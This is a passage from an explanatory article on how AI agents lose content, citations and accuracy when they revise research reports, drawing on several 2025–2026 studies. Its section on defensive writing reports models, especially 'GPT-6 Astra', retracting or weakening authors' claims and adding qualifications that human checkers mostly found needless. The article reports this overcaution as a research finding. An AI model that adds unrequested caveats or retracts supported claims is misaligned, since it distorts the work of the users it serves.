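| DR Tulu | 11.4% | 23.5% | 14.0% | +0.3 | −4.8 |

All five agents made over 90% of the requested content changes. But averaged over the three kinds of feedback, they damaged between 16% (DR Tulu) and 28% (Perplexity) of the content they had already covered. They did more than twice as much damage when asked for one specific addition as when asked generally to reflect. The researchers suggest that agents edit more aggressively when they have a specific target.

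Coverage fell by less than the break rates might suggest, because a rewritten report also meets some criteria that the first draft missed. Two independent drafts on the same question would also differ in which criteria they meet. The paper gives no break rate for such a pair, so we can't tell how close the agents came to writing a new report. But the losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in coverage was statistically significant for every agent except DR Tulu after content feedback, and for all five after format feedback. Two of the researchers also checked 30 criteria that the judge had marked as broken, and agreed with about 96% of its scores.

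The losses after format feedback are the most surprising, because nobody had asked for different content. One user wanted more varied sentences in a report on the software company Palantir. The agent's new version was livelier but left out a paragraph about the company going public and expanding beyond government work.

Revision damaged citations even more than content. In OpenAI's reports, the average number of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 20.6 in the first draft to 11.4 after content feedback. Perplexity's agent returned no citations in 68% of its reports after being asked to reflect, and in 21% after format feedback. In another example, a first draft about DeepSeek's models listed 34 sources and cited them in the text. The revision listed 20 and dropped the in-text citations, so a reader could no longer tell which source went with which claim.

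Reflection clearly increased coverage for only one agent, LangChain's, by 3.6 percentage points. Its revised reports made about eleven more claims on average, but only two more that a cited source supported, so citation accuracy and groundedness both fell.

### Do more rounds or a separate editor help?

The researchers continued the test on 75 of the questions, with three revisions after the first draft, each responding to one new content request. OpenAI's, LangChain's and DR Tulu's agents slowly gained coverage, while the other two made little progress or got worse. After the last revision, OpenAI's agent was 9 points below the coverage it would have reached by making every requested change and losing nothing, and Perplexity's was 26 points below.

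The agents also undid their own corrections. After the first revision, Perplexity's reports satisfied 90% of the requests made so far, but after the third they satisfied only 66%. The agent still had all the earlier drafts and requests in its context, so missing information can't explain the drop.

Sending requests together works better than sending them one at a time. When a single message asked for several additions, coverage rose more, the break rate fell, and the incorporation rate stayed high.

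Two simple remedies reduced the damage to content. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's request into a step-by-step plan of local edits, with an instruction to change nothing else. In the second, a separate model, Qwen3-30B, revised the report instead of the agent and could search the web up to ten times. For OpenAI's reports, the results after content feedback were:

| Who revised the report | Break rate | Coverage | Citation accuracy |
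|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| The agent, with an edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| A separate model | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |

With the separate model, revision increased coverage instead of reducing it, but citation accuracy fell from 74.6% to about 44%. On DR Tulu's reports, the separate model also preserved content best, while the edit plan slightly improved the citations. A developer who measured only coverage would choose the separate model in both cases without seeing its effect on citations.

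Most of these were small models from 2025, and larger ones may revise more carefully. The researchers tried OpenAI's larger o3 on only ten questions, where each report cost an estimated $5 to $8. o3 broke 19.1% of covered criteria after content feedback and 4.6% after reflection, but reflection still lowered its citation accuracy by 21.7 points. Ten questions are too few to compare o3 with o4-mini, but the results suggest that a larger model doesn't remove the problem.

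### Why does a rewritten text lose content?

To keep a sentence in a regenerated report, the model has to copy it from the old draft one token at a time. It can do this accurately, but a request to revise makes it more likely to rephrase or shorten the sentence, or reorganize the report.

When a model revises a finished report, it often no longer has the notes. If the first revision changes "12% had driven before" to "few had driven before", a second revision based only on that text can't recover the figure. If the model searches again, it may find different sources and then have to match claims to citations again.

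If every revision lost 10% of the facts in a report, 100 facts would shrink to 90, 81, 73 and finally 66 after four rounds:

100 × 0.9⁴ = 65.6

Real losses may not follow this formula, because some facts are easier to lose than others. Suppose 80 of the 100 facts are so central that they always survive, and each of the other 20 has a 50% chance of being lost in each revision. The first revision still loses 10 facts, but after four revisions about 81 are left instead of 66. A model can also restore a lost fact if it still has the notes or an earlier draft.

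Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how losses build up over many edits. They gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks in which the second undoes the first. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into files by expense type, then merge the files back together in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model never saw the original again. A program then compared the result with the original, using rules written for that type of document.

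After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost an average of 25% of the content. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after the first pair and 71.5% after the tenth. If it had kept losing content at the first pair's rate, only 56% would have been left after ten. The losses slowed but continued, and after 50 pairs GPT 5.4 had slightly less than 60% left, compared with the 5% or so that would have remained at the first pair's rate.

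Most of the loss was sudden, though averages like these make it look gradual. About 80% of the total came from single pairs of edits that each lowered a document's score by at least 10 points. GPT 5.4 had at least one such failure in 55% of its runs. A developer who tests one or two revisions may therefore see excellent results and still get a badly damaged report later.

Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, and the best models mostly by altering it. Altered content is harder to notice in a report. A missing paragraph on road traffic leaves a visible gap, but a fall of 4% that has become 14% looks like any other figure, especially if the citation is still there.

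Longer documents lost more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of a 1,000-token document but 59.9% of a 10,000-token one, the length of many research reports. But these tests were harsher than an ordinary revision. Many tasks reorganized the whole document, which is harder than changing one part, and the documents included recipes, music and program code as well as prose. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT 5.4, kept only 14.7%.

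In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it had become a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation for hitting a large rock. Translation through French, which is closer to English, did much less damage. When the models rephrased English texts without translating them, facts also disappeared, though more steadily.

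Passing a text through Thai 100 times is more extreme than ordinary revision, but the experiments also show what slows the losses. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token, helped. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, while at the highest setting it kept falling. A strict instruction not to add, omit or change any detail also helped. A system that revises reports can use both at no extra cost, although a low temperature can't correct an error that is already in the draft.

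### Does revision weaken claims?

Revision can change a claim while keeping the fact it is based on. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* tracked 482 claims in 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. Twelve models revised each paragraph to hold up under peer review, without seeing the rest of the paper. Another model then classified each claim as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped.

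GPT-6 Astra weakened or limited 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%. The figures were 15% and 0.2% for GPT-4o, and 12% and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Newer GPT models also added more qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported, such as saying that the results don't prove a certain conclusion.

The number of unsupported qualifications the models added depended heavily on the instruction. When asked only to polish a paragraph, they added hardly any, and GPT-6 Astra retracted almost nothing even after three rounds. They added the most when told to address the concerns of a likely reviewer. A request for scientific accuracy that didn't mention reviewers also produced much of this caution.

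In a further test, the models criticized a paragraph themselves and then revised it, three times in a row, a procedure similar to Self-Refine. After the first round, GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25.3% of the authors' claims and Claude Opus 5.5 only 1.2%. Astra's figure fell to 17.4% by the third round, so these changes didn't steadily accumulate either. The paragraphs also grew to two or three times their original length.

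Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's treatment of 58 claims with the full papers and agreed that 28 changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. Among the claims that both students found supported, there were none that both said the model had retracted. The students' judgments are better evidence than the verdicts of a model judge that saw only a list of facts from each paper. Two other students checked a sample of that judge's verdicts and agreed with none of the 12 "overstated" ones, and the researchers drew no conclusions from the judge.

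The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information. They considered 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

A review of this kind could be worthwhile for a research report, since so many conclusions in first drafts are stronger than their evidence. But a system that keeps revising until a model reviewer approves the draft may add needless qualifications. When the researchers removed only the qualifications from the revised paragraphs, two model reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10, although part of the drop may reflect other content lost in the cuts. But four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's cautious versions harder to read than its polished ones.

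### Is it safer to change only part of the text?

The most direct way to protect a passage is to exclude it from the revision. If a program replaces only one paragraph, the model can't damage the others. The *Aegix Pulse* system records which parts of a text a revision may change and which must stay the same.

To guarantee that the rest of a report stays the same, the program has to restrict what the model can change, because a model with editing tools may not use them sparingly. When Laban and colleagues let four GPT models read files, write files and run code, all four lost more content than they did without these tools. GPT 5.4 kept 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without. The models often rewrote whole files instead of making targeted changes. The tools were basic, and the tasks were hard to solve with a short program, so a better system might do better.

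Local edits can make a report inconsistent, because passages depend on one another. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a test in which an agent adds a definition to Section 2, uses it in an example in Section 3 and refers to both in Section 5. If a later edit changes the definition, the other two passages have to change as well. In the report about free buses, a ridership figure that needs correcting may also appear in the introduction and the conclusion, and an editor given only one section will leave the old figure in the others. The system therefore has to keep track of which passages use the same fact, or check the whole report afterwards.

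The model's training also affects what it deletes. *RLDE* (2026) describes an editing model trained with rewards for good revisions. Without a penalty for losing meaning, the model cut texts to 55% of their length. With penalties for lost meaning and changes in length, it kept 97% of their length. The shorter versions improved more on a readability score, so judging by that score alone would favor the model that deleted almost half the text.

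### Should the editor work from sources or claims?

An editor needs evidence to correct an unsupported statement. Singha Roy and colleagues reduced overstated conclusions by giving the writer the original documents and telling it to match its claims to the evidence. But extra documents can cause an editor to lose more of the content. In tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT 5.4 kept 77.8% of the content when it saw only the documents it had to edit, compared with 71.5% when it also saw related but unnecessary ones. An editor should therefore have the sources for the passage it is changing, but not every note from the research.

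Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, take this a step further by breaking new sources into claims before changing the text. The name comes from software development, where a "pull request" is a proposed change that others can review before accepting it. Their method has four steps:

1. A model extracts individual claims from the new sources.
2. It compares each claim with those already in the document and labels it as covered, conflicting or absent.
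3. It drops covered and irrelevant claims, flags conflicts for a person to review and assigns the remaining claims to sections.
4. It rewrites only the sections that receive new claims.

Suppose a new survey finds that 20% of the passengers who switched to the free buses used to drive, but the figure in the report is 12%. An ordinary revision might replace one figure with the other without noting the conflict. This method flags it, so someone can check whether the surveys covered the same group.

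Martin and Van Durme tested the method on updating reports with a second set of sources. They compared it with writing a new report from all the sources, and with revising each section directly from the text of the new sources. All three methods used Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives averages over three versions of the test. In the first, the new sources were more recent; in the second, they contradicted the old ones; and in the third, they contained half of the expected facts.

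| Method | Claims supported by sources | Facts from old sources covered | Facts from new sources covered | Length compared with old report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New report from all sources | 87% | 50% | 28% | 1.2 times |
| Sections revised from source text | 66% | 67% | 53% | 4.3 times |
| Sections revised from checked claims | 79% | 78% | 63% | 4.7 times |

Revising from checked claims was better than revising from source text on all three measures, so having the sources in view wasn't enough by itself. It is less clear whether revising from checked claims was also better than writing a new report. The new reports covered far fewer facts, but a larger share of their claims had support, and they were only about a quarter as long as the updated ones. The updated reports grew almost fivefold at the first update, which won't suit a user who wants a short report.

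The old reports covered only 43% of the facts in their own sources, so they had plenty of room for improvement. Some of the missing facts appeared again in the new sources, and the updates could add them without going back to the old ones. The experiment also had no human reviewer. The system left out every conflicting claim, which helped its accuracy but would leave a reader without the new figure. No one has yet tested whether the list of proposed claims helps people make better decisions.

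A record of sources can also reveal when a claim no longer matches its evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues call this "claim drift" in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026). In one case, a system planned to add a component to an existing model, then tested a replacement model instead. A paper that still described the original plan would attribute a real result to the wrong method. Their system, XCIENTIST, links each claim to source passages, code and experiments. In an audit of three research tasks, 3.6% to 16.7% of its claims didn't match their evidence or couldn't be checked, a lower share than for three other systems in every comparison. Most of the difference came from fewer claims that couldn't be checked, rather than fewer proven mismatches.

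### Can a report stay up to date without starting over?

Some reports, such as a yearly review of the insurance market, need regular updates. An agent can research the subject again and write a new report, or keep the old one and change only what is out of date. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* tests the second approach.

The system stores the outline, sections and sources separately. For each source, it keeps the address, title, full text and date of the last update. To prepare a new version, a program downloads the pages again and compares them with the stored copies. If the similarity falls below 90%, a model looks for claims that have changed. The agent also searches for new sources, then keeps, revises or extends each section.

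The researchers simulated yearly updates from 2016 to 2025 by limiting the search engine to pages published by the end of each year. Each updated report was based on the one from the year before. The researchers compared the updated reports with new reports for the same year, using the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench.

| Models and method | RACE | Text overlap with previous year (0 to 1) | Tokens per report | Searches per report |
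|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open models, new report | 48.75 | 0.17 | 3.78 million | 45 |
| Open models, update | 49.20 | 0.68 | 2.52 million | 18 |
| GPT-5 and open models, new report | 51.05 | 0.15 | 7.00 million | 105 |
| GPT-5 and open models, update | 51.25 | 0.48 | 5.69 million | 52 |

The updates kept far more of the earlier text and used 19% to 33% fewer tokens, while the RACE scores stayed about the same. Repeated revision therefore caused no visible decline in quality, unlike in the tests reported in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. One likely reason is that the agent could leave whole sections unchanged. It also had access to the stored sources, whereas an agent revising after user feedback may have to find its evidence again.

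However, RACE can't show whether the updates were faithful, and the researchers did not measure citation accuracy or a break rate. High overlap with last year's text is good if the text is correct, but it also preserves mistakes. If the first version gave the wrong figure for an insurer's total assets and the source page never changes, nothing prompts the system to check the figure again.

The simulation also barely tested how the system detects changes to existing pages. The search engine could exclude pages published after a given year, but it couldn't show what an older page had looked like in that year. In a real update, more sources might contain changed figures, and more sections might depend on them.

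The savings also depend on how much has changed. When the researchers updated reports after ten years instead of one, each update used 45% more tokens than a new report and was slightly lower in quality.
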